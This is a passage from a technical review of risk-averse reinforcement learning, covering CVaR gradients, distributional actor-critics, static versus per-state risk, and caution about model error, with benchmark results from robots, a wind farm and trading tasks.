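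Kim and Min proposed predictive CVaR gradients in 2024. Their method trains a second network to estimate the probability that the episode will end in the tail, given the state and the reward so far. The learner multiplies each reward by this probability, so if an episode has a 20% chance of ending in the tail, its next reward counts for a fifth of its value. The method therefore depends on accurate predictions, which can be hard to learn.

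### Quantile gradients

Luo and Delage's own method uses the fact that CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels up to α. They maximize

(1 − ω) CVaR(Z) + ω × (the average of VaR at level β, for β between 0 and α).

The two terms are equal, so ω changes only how the learner estimates the gradient, not which policy is best. VaR decomposes step by step, so the second term can use every step of every episode.

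A second network predicts the quantiles of the remaining return in each state. At the start of an episode, the learner draws a level β between 0 and α and takes the predicted β-quantile as its target. After each reward, it updates the target as in the primal method and finds the level at which the next state's quantile reaches the new target.

In the simplest version, an action gets a credit of β if the reward plus a randomly drawn quantile of the next state's return is at least the target, and a penalty of 1 − β if that sum is below the target. At β = 0.05, the credit is 0.05 and the penalty is 0.95, so they cancel on average when 5% of outcomes fall below the target. An action that goes well gets credit even if the episode's return is outside the tail.

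Luo and Delage initially set ω to 0.5 and, in two of their three tasks, later reduced it to 0. Training in those two tasks therefore ends with the standard gradient and keeps that gradient's convergence guarantee. They have not proved that the quantile part converges by itself.

The comparison used 20 episodes per update and ten training runs per method. The risk level was 0.1 in the maze and 0.2 in the other two tasks.

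| Method | Maze | LunarLander | Balancing a pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR gradient | Failed | Slow | Slow but cautious |
| Predictive gradient | Failed after early progress | Failed | High return, not reliably cautious |
| Return capping | High return, cautious in some runs | High return, less cautious | High return, not reliably cautious |
| Mixture policy | No test | Slightly better than standard | Faster than standard |
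| Quantile gradient | Cautious path in all runs | Nearly always landed on the safe side | High return and cautious |

The small batches make this a hard test for the standard method. At α = 0.1, the tail of a 20-episode batch contains two episodes. One sets the threshold, so only the other determines the gradient. Return capping may also do better in its original form, which reuses old episodes, than in the version tested here.

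In all three tasks, the danger is random reward that averages zero, so a policy can avoid it with little or no loss of average return. The results show which methods can find a cautious policy, but give little evidence about how they perform when caution requires giving up much average return. Luo and Delage left out HalfCheetah and Ant because policies there can get high returns while wandering near the start. This also makes the mixture's earlier success on those tasks harder to interpret. They did not test CeSoR because it needs control over the environment, so it is unclear whether the quantile gradient would beat it where that control is available.

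## How do distributional actor-critics turn return quantiles into caution?

The standard CVaR gradient discards every episode outside the tail, but a distributional critic can learn from every step of every episode, including old ones. The critic is a network that predicts the quantiles of the return for each state and action. A second network, the actor, learns to choose actions whose predicted returns are high even at the low quantiles. This works with continuous actions such as joint torques, but in its usual form it does not maximize the CVaR of the episode's return.

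### Learning the quantiles

An ordinary critic learns the mean return after taking action a in state s. A distributional critic learns the whole distribution of that return, Z(s, a), using the distributional Bellman equation:

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as r + γZ(s′, a′).

For a fixed policy, applying this equation repeatedly converges to the true distribution, because each pass multiplies the largest error in any quantile by at most γ.

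Quantiles need more care than means. If an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 100, its mean is 50, but its 0.1-quantile is 0, which is not the average of the two states' quantiles. The learner therefore uses quantile regression. For each observed transition, it picks a level τ to update and a level τ′ for the next state, both between 0 and 1, and computes the error

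δ = r + γZ_τ′(s′, a′) − Z_τ(s, a),

where Z_τ is the predicted τ-quantile. It then reduces the quantile Huber loss,

|τ − 1{δ < 0}| × L(δ),

where 1{δ < 0} is 1 if δ is negative and 0 otherwise, and L(δ) is δ²/(2κ) for errors up to κ in size and |δ| − κ/2 for larger ones.

At τ = 0.1, the first factor is 0.9 when the target falls below the prediction and 0.1 when it falls above. When errors are large, the upward and downward pulls on the prediction balance once a tenth of the targets lie below it, which is the definition of the 0.1-quantile. The learner repeats this for many pairs of levels.

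The squared part of L smooths learning when errors are near zero, but it also biases the quantile estimate. Suppose the return is 0 with probability 0.2 and 1 otherwise. The 0.1-quantile is 0, but with κ = 1 the prediction that minimizes the loss is 0.31. This prediction understates the risk, so κ should be small compared with the spread of returns.

### Sampling the low quantiles

Early quantile critics predicted a fixed list of quantiles. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) instead made the quantile level τ an input, so that one network, IQN, can predict any quantile. When it chose actions by expected return, IQN came close to the best agent of the time on 57 Atari games.

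The same network can make cautious choices. A distortion risk measure is an average of quantiles with unequal weights, and the agent can compute one by drawing levels unevenly:

score(s, a) = E[Z_β(τ)(s, a)], with τ uniform between 0 and 1.

The function β changes each quantile level τ before it enters the network. With β(τ) = τ, the score is the mean. With β(τ) = ατ, all levels fall between 0 and α, so the score is CVaR. The agent estimates each action's score from a handful of samples and takes the action with the highest score.

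The Wang distortion shifts levels along the normal curve,

β(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A negative η favors low quantiles without ignoring the high ones. If returns are normally distributed, the score is the mean plus η standard deviations.

Cumulative probability weighting (CPW) comes from research on how people judge gambles. It replaces a cumulative probability p by

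w(p) = p^η / (p^η + (1 − p)^η)^(1/η).

With η = 0.71, a value estimated from human choices, it exaggerates both rare disasters and rare successes.

Suppose a critic predicts ten quantiles for two ways of driving, each standing for a tenth of outcomes:

- Fast: −40, 0, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100, 120
- Slow: 30, 34, 36, 38, 40, 40, 42, 44, 46, 50

| Measure | Weight on worst tenth | Weight on best tenth | Fast | Slow |
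|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50 | 40 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | −20 | 32 |
| Wang, η = −0.75 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 16.5 | 36.0 |
| CPW, η = 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 52.5 | 40.6 |

An agent that maximizes CVaR or the Wang measure drives slowly. Driving fast scores even higher under CPW than under the mean, so CPW is a poor choice for a designer who wants caution.

CPW is also easy to apply backwards. To get the weights in the table, the agent must sample with β set to the inverse function of w. With β = w, the worst tenth gets only about 4.5% of the samples. This mistake is easy to make from the formulas of Dabney and colleagues, because the integral beside their sampling rule uses β where the rule implies the inverse of β.

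### An actor for continuous actions

IQN compares the scores of all available actions, which is easy with a dozen joystick moves. A robot that sets six torques at once has too many possible actions to compare, and searching for the best combination at every step would be slow. An actor network instead learns to output a good action directly. The critic takes the action as an input, so the learner can calculate how a small change in the action would change the score and adjust the actor to produce higher-scoring actions.

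DSAC, which Ma and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds a distributional critic to soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm that rewards the policy for staying random so that it keeps exploring. Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues (2026), in *Every minute counts*, use an actor of this type. It maximizes

E[ Ψ(Z(s, a)) − k ln π(a | s) ],

where Ψ is a risk measure such as CVaR and k sets the value of randomness. The average is over states from past experience and actions from the current policy.

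The bonus for randomness can conflict with caution because random actions add risk. The critic's quantiles also include expected future bonuses, so a risk measure applied to those quantiles partly measures the policy's own randomness.

### Learning caution from a fixed dataset

Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to avoid risky exploration altogether. Their method, O-RAAC, learns only from data that another policy has already collected. Its actor maximizes

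E[ CVaR(Z(s, π(s))) ]

over the states in the dataset, or the same expression with another distortion measure.

In offline reinforcement learning, the critic must estimate the value of actions missing from the data, and the actor then learns to pick actions whose estimates are too high. O-RAAC limits this by writing the action as b + λξ(s, b), where a network trained to imitate the data proposes b and the actor adds only a small correction ξ, scaled by λ.

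They first tested the method without the imitation part, on a simulated car that could gather new experience. The car has to cover a set distance quickly. Each step subtracts 10 from the return, arriving adds 370, and each step above the speed limit has a 20% chance of a penalty of 25. At α = 0.1, the car learned to stay below the limit and arrived in 33 steps with a return of 48. Its CVaR was also 48 because it no longer risked a penalty. A policy trained on the mean arrived in 24 steps with a mean return of 80 and a CVaR of 16.

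A third method, WCPG, also optimized CVaR but assumed that returns are normally distributed. It underestimated the risk of speeding, and its policy drove like the one trained on the mean, which shows the benefit of learning the quantiles directly.

The offline tests used three simulated robots that received random penalties. The half-cheetah, for example, lost 70 points with probability 0.1 at every step above a set speed. The table gives results from medium-quality data, listing the CVaR at α = 0.1 and then the mean. O-D4PG is the same design trained on the mean, and BEAR is another offline method that ignores risk.

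| Robot | O-RAAC | O-D4PG | BEAR | Policy that collected the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 214, 331 | 66, 341 | 15, 312 | 9, 344 |
| Walker | 751, 1282 | 31, 308 | 517, 1318 | −56, 727 |
| Hopper | 1416, 1482 | 1008, 1098 | 1252, 1575 | 674, 1068 |

On the half-cheetah, O-RAAC more than tripled O-D4PG's CVaR, though its mean was 3% lower. On the other two robots, it improved both the mean and the CVaR, partly because the robots it controlled stayed upright longer. Without the imitation component, the CVaR fell to between −55 and 71, so staying close to the data mattered at least as much as the risk measure.

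### A fresh CVaR at every state

IQN, DSAC and O-RAAC all reapply the risk measure in each state to the whole return that follows. Lim and Malik's objection that the resulting policy may be optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR therefore applies to them. Muni and colleagues note that the problem affects a series of methods published from 2018 to 2024.

An example of this is the robot that risks a battery fault and then chooses between a safe job and a bold one. Suppose it can also stay at home and earn 15 for certain, and that α is 0.2.

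| Plan | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Go out, take the safe job | 20 | 20 |
| Go out, take the bold job | 9.5 | 27.5 |
| Stay at home | 15 | 15 |

Once the robot is out with a working battery, the bold job has the higher CVaR, so a per-state method learns to take it. Going out then has a CVaR of 9.5, so the robot stays at home. Every quantile the critic predicts is exact, but the robot follows neither the best static plan, which is to go out and take the safe job, nor the best nested plan, which is to go out and take the bold one.

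Without the option to stay at home, the same error makes the robot too bold, because it goes out and takes the bold job.

This weakens two arguments for O-RAAC. Armengol Urpí and colleagues cite a theorem by Ruszczyński to justify policies that look only at the current state, but the theorem concerns nested risk. They also use the adversary in the dual form of CVaR to explain why the policies should cope with changed conditions, but that dual form applies to the CVaR of a policy's whole return, which is not what the actor maximizes. The measured improvements in CVaR remain valid, but the theory does not explain them.

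In some problems, a policy that depends only on the current state maximizes static CVaR. According to *Beyond CVaR* (2025), Lim and Malik's method is for this special case.

### Keeping the critic and changing the objective

*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) offers a more general fix that works for any spectral risk measure with bounded weights, including CVaR alone or mixed with the mean. *Beyond CVaR* uses the same idea without an actor.

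The method builds on the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. For CVaR, the learner reads the α-quantile q of the return from the start of the episode off the critic and defines

h(z) = q − (1/α)(q − z)⁺.

For other spectral measures, h is a weighted sum of such functions, one for each quantile. While h stays fixed, the objective is the ordinary expectation of h(Z), which has a Bellman equation as long as the state includes the discounted reward so far, k, and the current discount factor, γᵗ. The actor then maximizes

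E[ h(k + γᵗZ(s, a)) ] / γᵗ.

For CVaR, this is the same as tracking the remaining target (q − k)/γᵗ, as the primal exact method does. The learner trains the actor and critic for a while, recalculates h from the new return distribution, and repeats.

In the battery example, suppose the robot currently goes out and takes the safe job. The 0.2-quantile of its return is 40. With the h computed from that quantile, the safe job scores 40 and the bold one 25, so the robot keeps to the plan with the best static CVaR.

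Moghimi and Ku prove two results for problems with finitely many states, counting the added variables as part of the state. First, with h fixed, a standard form of policy gradient converges to the best policy. Second, the alternation never lowers the risk measure, and its gradient approaches zero. The method can therefore still stop at a local optimum. For example, if the robot starts out staying at home, q is 15. Staying then scores 15, going out for the safe job 7.5 and going out for the bold job about 5.3, so the robot never leaves. Neither result applies to neural networks, whose random updates might or might not lead the robot to leave.

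In the 2026 version, Moghimi and Ku compare their method with DSAC on a simulated HIV treatment task and three robot tasks with random penalties. The risk-averse versions of both methods optimize a mixture of the mean and CVaR, and DSAC does so state by state. Their method uses TD3, an actor-critic with a deterministic policy. The table gives CVaR at α = 0.1 for the HIV task and α = 0.2 for the robot tasks, scaled so that 0 is a random policy's mean return and 100 is an expert's.

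| Task | DSAC, mean | DSAC, per-state risk | TD3, mean | TD3, static risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 28 | 31 | 45 | 54 |
| Half-cheetah | 68 | 70 | 76 | 93 |
| Hopper | 53 | 47 | 95 | 99 |
| Walker | 31 | 27 | 67 | 94 |

The last column has the highest number in every row, but TD3 beat DSAC even when both ignored risk, so it is fairer to compare each method with its own version trained on the mean. Static risk raised CVaR by 4 to 27 points, while per-state risk changed it by between −6 and +3. Some of the gain may come from the distributional critic, which plain TD3 lacks. The results for the hopper and for DSAC on the walker are also uncertain, because each method had five training runs and the runs differed widely.

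Moghimi and Ku made a cleaner comparison on a trading task by running TD3 with the same spectral risk measure applied in both ways. Applying it per state produced more conservative policies, with lower average returns when the designer specified strong risk aversion.

*On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) offers another repair that combines a distributional critic with the static CVaR of the episode. A recent distributional operator for static risk is also an option, but Muni and colleagues note that it gives the learner as little guidance during the episode as the original primal method.

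### When the critic gets the tail wrong

All these methods depend on the quantiles that are hardest to learn. With normally distributed returns and independent samples, an estimate of the 1% quantile has about three times the standard error of an estimate of the median. A critic's targets also include its own predictions for the next state, so errors spread from state to state. Because the actor is trained to choose actions with a good predicted tail, it is likely to choose some whose risk the critic underestimates. Moghimi and Ku reduce this underestimation by training two critics and using the more pessimistic one for each target.

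A network can also predict a 0.1-quantile that is higher than its 0.2-quantile. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) describes variants that force the quantiles into the right order. This constraint rules out impossible distributions but cannot make up for a lack of bad episodes in the data.

Improving the tail is even harder with a fixed dataset. When Moghimi and Ku trained their method offline on the three robots, the risk objective raised the walker's CVaR from 70 to 82 but lowered the half-cheetah's from 43 to 39 and the hopper's from 57 to 43. They suggest that noisy estimates of the low quantiles caused these drops. O-RAAC may have the same problem on the half-cheetah, where training at α = 0.25 gave a higher CVaR at 0.1 (252) than training at α = 0.1 did (214).

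The data can also lack the cautious behavior the designer wants. Moghimi and Ku trained policies to divide money between US shares, gold and cash, using the records of an agent that had aimed for high returns. On later market data, their policies cut the portfolio's largest fall in value from 24% to 15% at best. Holding equal amounts of all three assets cut it to under 4% and gave a higher CVaR than any learned policy. The original agent had never spread its money like that, so a method that stays close to the data could not discover that strategy.

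### A wind farm that moves the price

Bruninx and colleagues apply a CVaR actor-critic to a 370-megawatt wind farm off the Belgian coast. The farm sells its power a day ahead, based on a forecast. If its output differs from the schedule, it pays or receives an imbalance price that becomes final only after each quarter-hour. When the price is negative, the farm earns money by producing less than planned. But the farm is so large that cutting its output can turn a surplus on the grid into a shortage. In that case, which Bruninx and colleagues call an overshoot, the price becomes positive and the farm has to pay for the power it held back.

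The controllers trained in a simulator built from 18 months of real grid and wind data and were tested on the following six months. The table gives the average cost in euros per megawatt of capacity per quarter hour, so a negative number is revenue.

| Controller | One decision per minute | One decision per quarter hour |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Price threshold, common in industry | 1.47 | 2.57 |
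| SAC | −0.02 | 1.81 |
| Distributional SAC, mean | −0.12 | 1.78 |
| Distributional SAC, CVaR | −0.07 and −0.09 | No test |

The distributional controller trained on the mean saves the whole farm about €1,240 per quarter hour compared with no control. Most of its advantage over the threshold rule comes from reinforcement learning and from acting every minute, and the distributional critic adds little.

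Training the mean-trained controller further with a CVaR objective at α = 0.05 reduced the time it held back power by 11% and the number of overshoots by 16%. At α = 0.01, the reductions were 15% and 27%. The reductions varied widely, reaching 50% in training runs where the mean-trained controller had overshot most often. Average revenue hardly changed.

Yet the CVaR of the farm's profit, which the policies were meant to improve, did not change significantly either. The mean-trained controller lost an average of €29 per megawatt in its worst 5% of quarter hours and €55 in its worst 1%. Bruninx and colleagues attribute many of these losses to forecasts that were too high. When the wind is weaker than expected and the price is positive, the farm is short of power, and no controller can increase the available wind.

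The critic may also have been too coarse. It predicted 32 quantiles, and if their levels were evenly spaced, each represented about 3% of outcomes, so the critic could not distinguish the worst 1% from the worst 3%. The actor reapplied CVaR every minute, and the study included no static version for comparison, so it is unclear whether a different objective would have reduced the tail losses that the farm can control.

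## Is the policy guarding against bad luck or against a wrong model?

A policy can do badly because it is unlucky or because the model behind it is wrong. CVaR can guard against either problem or both, depending on which outcomes it averages:

- **Chance-only CVaR** takes one model as given and averages the worst α fraction of episodes under it.
- **Model-only CVaR** starts from a posterior, the probabilities that the designer gives to the candidate models after seeing the data. It computes the policy's expected return under each model, then averages the worst α fraction of these expected returns.
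- **Joint CVaR** draws a model from the posterior and then an episode from that model. It averages the worst α fraction of all such episodes.

Suppose action A pays 0 or 100 on the flip of a coin known to be fair. Action B either always pays 0 or always pays 100. Both are equally likely, and the agent doesn't know which is true. At α = 0.5, the scores are:

| Objective | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance-only CVaR, under the average of the candidate models | 0 | 0 |
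| Model-only CVaR | 50 | 0 |
| Joint CVaR | 0 | 0 |

Only model-only CVaR distinguishes the two actions. It ignores A's coin flip because A has an expected return of 50 under every model. Rigter explains that using the expected return under each model suits a policy that runs many times, since good and bad luck then average out. Over 1,000 runs, A averages close to 50 per run, while B returns either 0 every time or 100 every time. For a patient who receives a treatment once, A's coin flip matters as much as the uncertainty about B.

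Chance-only and joint CVaR also differ once an episode has more than one step. If the agent plays B twice, it gets 0 or 200, so the joint CVaR is 0. Under the average model, the two plays are separate coin flips and the CVaR is 50, the same as for playing A twice. Joint CVaR can also account for learning. The agent can try B, then repeat it if it yields a reward or switch to A if it doesn't. This plan has a joint CVaR of 50, the same as playing A twice, but a mean of 125 rather than 100.

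### EPOpt's objective and its algorithm

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, trained simulated robots on many versions of a simulator that differed in mass, friction and other physical properties. Their stated objective is model-only CVaR, but each update of their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw 240 models.
2. Run one episode in each.
3. Keep the worst α fraction of the episodes.
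4. Improve the policy using only those episodes.

The return from one episode is a noisy estimate of a model's expected return, so a model can end up in the worst group through bad luck. The algorithm's objective is therefore closer to joint CVaR, and it would value action A at 0 instead of 50. Ranking models by their average return over 25 episodes each would raise A's value to about 42, but would take 25 times as many episodes.

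The difference was probably small in tests on a one-legged hopper. For the policy trained at α = 0.1, the 10th percentile of returns within a model was almost as high as the mean, so luck had little effect on returns. The table shows returns over a grid of hopper models.

| Training | Mean | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One model with average properties | 1,710 | 414 |
| Many models, α = 1 | 3,224 | 1,354 |
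| Many models, α = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,196 |
| Many models, α = 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 |
| Many models, α = 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 |

Training on many models nearly doubled the mean return. Lowering α to 0.1 then doubled the 10th percentile of returns and reduced the mean by 5%, while α = 0.5 gave no benefit.

EPOpt can also update its distribution of models after each episode in the target environment, giving more weight to the models that best explain what happened. In one test, the target was far from the models that the initial distribution favored. The hopper learned to move without falling after 5 target episodes and had a good policy after 11, while ordinary training from scratch would have needed more than 20,000. This was an early demonstration of transfer between models, but the target was only another setting of the same simulator.

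### Planning with an uncertain model

Rigter and colleagues optimize joint CVaR for an agent that updates its posterior during the episode. The equivalent adversary can multiply a model's probability by δ and the probabilities of the transitions under that model by ξ₁ to ξ_H, subject to

δ × ξ₁ × … × ξ_H ≤ 1/α.

At α = 0.5, the adversary uses its budget of 2 on the coin if the agent chooses A, and on the bad model if the agent chooses B. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide how to divide caution between bad luck and model error.

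Their planner searches a tree of possible futures, in which the agent's actions alternate with the adversary's changes and random next states. It builds on Chow and colleagues' faulty decomposition, so it may miss the best policy. The results below come from running each finished policy for 2,000 episodes, so they do not depend on the planner's CVaR estimates.

In one task, a player starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. The chance of winning is unknown but the same in every round, and it averages 91% under the prior (the probabilities assigned before seeing any data). Most of the possible games are either very favorable or very unfavorable, so one loss raises the chance of losing the next bet from 9% to 55%. The average model, which fixes the chance of winning at 91%, leaves it at 9%. The chance of losing the first two bets is therefore 0.8% under the average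 model, compared with 5% under the prior.

In the other task, an agent must drive to a destination over four types of road, and it learns how fast each type is as it drives. The table gives each policy's CVaR at the level used to plan or train it.

| Method | Betting, α = 0.03 | Betting, α = 0.2 | Driving, α = 0.03 | Driving, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CVaR, tree search | 10.0 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 27.8 |
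| Joint CVaR, policy gradient | 2.9 | 19.9 | 23.9 | 24.7 |
| Chance-only CVaR, average model | 0 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 20.4 |
| Highest mean | 0 | 17.1 | 5.6 | 21.5 |

At α = 0.03, the best policy in the betting game is not to bet. The chance-only planner bet and lost everything in the worst 3% of games. At α = 0.2, the standard errors in the betting game are about 1, so the three CVaR methods are too close to rank. Joint planning is also slow. The tree search took 18 to 79 seconds per betting game and more than three minutes per drive. It also needs a prior simple enough to update at every point in the tree.

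### One penalty for both kinds of uncertainty

When learning from a fixed dataset, O-RAAC guards against wrong value estimates by staying close to the data, and it handles risk separately. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, use risk aversion for both purposes. Their method, 1R2R, first trains an ensemble, a group of neural networks that each learn to predict the next state and reward. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere. 1R2R then repeats these steps:

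1. Start from a state in the dataset and let the policy choose an action.
2. Draw several possible next states from the ensemble.
3. Rank them by estimated value and keep only the worst α fraction.
4. Move to one of these at random, store the transition, and continue for a few steps.
5. Train an ordinary actor-critic on a mixture of stored and real transitions.

1R2R uses a form of nested CVaR because the selection happens at every step. It draws from the whole ensemble each time, so no single wrong model persists through an episode as it would under joint CVaR. The nested adversary's budget resets at every step, which compensates for this lack of persistence.

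A proposition shows how the two kinds of uncertainty combine. Suppose every network predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_A for the next state, and the centers of these distributions are themselves normally distributed with standard deviation σ_E. If the value V changes linearly with the next state, with slope K, the CVaR of the next state's value is

V(μ₀) − c |K| √(σ_A² + σ_E²), with c = φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α,

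where μ₀ is the average prediction and φ is the standard normal density. At α = 0.1, c is about 1.75. With K = 1, σ_A = 3 and σ_E = 4, the penalty is 8.8. More data can reduce σ_E to 0, which lowers the penalty to 5.3. An action with σ_A = 5 and no disagreement also has a penalty of 8.8, but more data will not lower it.

The first tests used D4RL, a standard benchmark with twelve datasets from three simulated robots. The robots' environments are deterministic, so caution can help only by guarding against model errors. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, 1R2R averaged 68, compared with 32 for O-RAAC and 61 for CODAC, another risk-sensitive offline method. When Rigter and colleagues removed 1R2R's selection of bad next states, training diverged on several datasets.

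Two tasks with real randomness help separate protection against bad luck from protection against a wrong model. In one, the agent exchanges currency before a deadline, and in the other it chooses drug doses for HIV. Each cell gives the CVaR at α = 0.1, followed by the mean.

| Method | What it guards against | Currency | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | Both | 64.0, 78.8 | 53.9, 73.5 |
| 1R2R with one network | Chance | 61.3, 80.1 | 47.3, 64.3 |
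| 1R2R without selection | Neither | 31.4, 99.7 | 41.2, 56.7 |
| RAMBO | Model error | 28.7, 99.6 | 52.5, 73.3 |
| CODAC | Both, by separate means | 67.6, 74.0 | 26.7, 59.9 |
| O-RAAC | Both, by separate means | 0, 0 | 0.5, 6.6 |

RAMBO trains its model to be pessimistic about actions outside the data but does not account for chance. In the currency task, where the main danger was an unlucky exchange rate, RAMBO did no better on CVaR than 1R2R without selection, while 1R2R with a single network gave almost the full benefit. In the HIV task, RAMBO did about as well as 1R2R, so guarding against model error may have been enough. However, the HIV results for the two reduced versions of 1R2R varied widely between training runs.

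Rigter and colleagues also added random pushes to the hopper and the walker. 1R2R was best or close to best on datasets that recorded a robot's training up to a medium level. It did much worse on data that mixed medium and expert behavior. For the walker with strong pushes, its CVaR was 11, compared with 60 for TD3+BC, which ignores risk. In all these tests, the researchers chose 1R2R's risk level by trying policies in the actual environment, which a designer who has only a dataset cannot do.

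### Disagreement between critics

Uncertainty from lack of data is greatest early in training, when crashes can damage a real robot. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) taught a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast off-road. They trained an ensemble of distributional critics, pooled the predicted return distributions, and applied CVaR to the pooled distribution at every state.

When the critics' predictions are pooled, a single critic that predicts a crash can sharply lower the CVaR. Suppose four critics predict a return of 100 with certainty, while a fifth predicts a 50% chance of a crash with a return of 0. The pooled distribution has a 10% chance of a crash, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0, while the average of the five separate CVaRs is 80. Stachowicz and Levine prove that pooling never gives a higher CVaR than averaging. In one simulated rollover, only one critic predicted the failure,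 and the pooled CVaR dropped sharply while the mean stayed high.

RACER also limits the car's speed at first and raises the limit as the pooled CVaR allows. On the real car, it had 2 failures during training, compared with 4 for ordinary SAC. None of RACER's failures happened above 2 meters per second, compared with 2 of SAC's. It also reached a higher final speed, 3.3 meters per second against 2.9. These counts are too small to show much by themselves, but the simulations had many more failures:

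| Method | Failures, flat ground | Failures, bumpy ground | Final speed, flat ground (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 363 | 5.9 |
| RACER | 69 | 100 | 6.8 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 165 | 6.1 |
| RACER without speed limits | 108 | 152 | 6.9 |

Accounting for epistemic uncertainty cut failures by about 40%. Most of the improvement over SAC remained without this step, so that part came from applying CVaR to the randomness in outcomes and from the speed limits.

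In *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yoo and Woo (2025) use disagreement among critics to decide how much to distrust the predicted return distribution. They consider all distributions within a certain distance of the most pessimistic critic's prediction and maximize the lowest CVaR among them. The distance grows when the critics disagree. They also assume the lowest mean and the highest standard deviation that any critic predicts.

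On currency trading with borrowed money, this raised the CVaR at α = 0.5 from 454 to 557, but the results of the five training runs had a standard deviation of 173. The improvement was clearer with the Wang measure, which rose from 1,308 to 1,640. On stock trading, where uncertainty was lower, the CVaR hardly changed. Improving the quantile estimates had a larger effect, and one technique for doing so raised the CVaR on currency trading from 154 to 476 without any allowance for model error.

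### When should caution about the model fade?

As an agent gathers relevant data, it should become less cautious about errors in its model but remain cautious about chance, because more data won't make A's coin safer.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) shows how CVaR can fail when an agent doesn't allow for errors in its model. A car plans from a dataset and can take a shortcut through three hazardous cells, where it crashes on about 27% of drives. If the cells are equally dangerous, each causes a crash about 10% of the time, and there is a 35% chance that ten observations of one cell include no crash. An agent that applied CVaR to the estimated crash rates drove into the hazard as long as the data contained no crashes, because CVaR ignores a crash whose estimated probability is zero.

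Their own agent keeps every crash probability that explains the data reasonably well and plans for the worst of them. Suppose it keeps each value whose likelihood is at least 5% of the best value's. The highest plausible probability is then 26% after 10 observations without a crash, 3% after 100, and 0.3% after 1,000. This agent never crashed in their tests. It avoided the shortcut at first because the risk was unknown, and later because the data showed that the risk was high. A designer can set the size of the plausible set and α separately, and so control each kind of caution.

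Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how fast caution fades when the agent applies model-only CVaR at every step. With N observations of the chosen action in a state, each step lowers the estimated value by an average of about

cγσ/√N,

where c is the same factor as in 1R2R's penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value. At α = 0.1, with γ = 0.95, σ = 10 and N = 100, this is 1.7 per step. If it is the same in every state, it adds up to 33 over a long episode. With 100 times as much data, the total falls to 3.3.

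The theorem assumes that the agent keeps gathering data on every state the policy visits. But an agent that avoids an action because it has little data on that action will never learn more about it. Wang and Zhou address this by drawing about 1/α models from the posterior and using the lowest value among them. Sometimes all the drawn models favor the uncertain action, so the agent tries it.

In the example with actions A and B, the agent tries B only if B returns 100 in every draw. At α = 0.5 it makes two draws, so it tries B in a quarter of episodes. At α = 0.1 it makes ten draws and tries B in only about one in 1,000 episodes, even though a single try would show what B returns. Strong caution about the model can therefore make an agent lose a lot of reward when it could safely learn more, but it makes sense when a single try could destroy the robot.

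Old data can also become misleading. Rajeswaran and colleagues mention wear and tear, which changes a robot's dynamics over time. A posterior that weights all data equally would concentrate around dynamics the robot no longer has.

### When every model makes the same mistake

An ensemble reveals only errors on which its members differ. If every network overestimates a floor's grip by the same amount, adding more networks like them doesn't reveal the error. Lowering α doesn't help either if every network gives a slip zero probability, because CVaR's adversary cannot raise a probability of zero.

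The networks are likely to share errors because they usually learn from the same data and have the same form. In 1R2R, for example, each network predicts a normal distribution. If a gust of wind either misses a drone or knocks it far off course, all the networks may predict a moderate push that never happens. A Bayesian posterior has the same weakness, since no amount of data can raise the probability of a model that the prior excludes.

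Löhr and colleagues found signs of this problem in classifiers trained on pictures of blood cells. As they distorted the test images more, accuracy fell considerably, but the sets of plausible predictions from ensembles and similar methods grew only slightly. The sets from their own method, which measures how close a new image is to the training examples, grew much more.

In a separate test of telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones, several ensembles scored about 0.92, against 0.93 for the new method, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Disagreement within an ensemble may therefore be better at showing which situations are unfamiliar than at showing how wrong the model could be in them, and a risk-averse policy needs both kinds of information.

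Some methods are designed to create disagreement between critics where data are missing. RACER trains its critics to make more spread-out predictions for actions beyond the current speed limit. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a system for self-driving cars that includes a safeguard to keep its critics from becoming identical. The system estimates uncertainty about the model from disagreement between critics, and randomness in outcomes from the spread of their predicted returns.

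A policy may still cope with an error that all its models share. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a hopper policy on models that differed in friction, damping and inertia but all had a torso mass of 6. The policy worked over a broad range of other masses, probably because some of the precautions it learned for the other properties also helped with mass. The range was wider when the training models also differed in mass. Varying a property by hand does not depend on disagreement between networks, but the designer has to know which property might be wrong.

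## Can one trained policy be set to any level of caution at deployment?

A designer may not know the right risk level until a policy is in use, and training a separate policy for every level takes a lot of computation. A risk-conditioned policy takes α as an input alongside the state, so an operator can change its caution without retraining it. In most tests, such policies become more cautious as α falls. But in some tasks, a single policy trained at a low α does almost as well at every level.

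### Training on many levels at once

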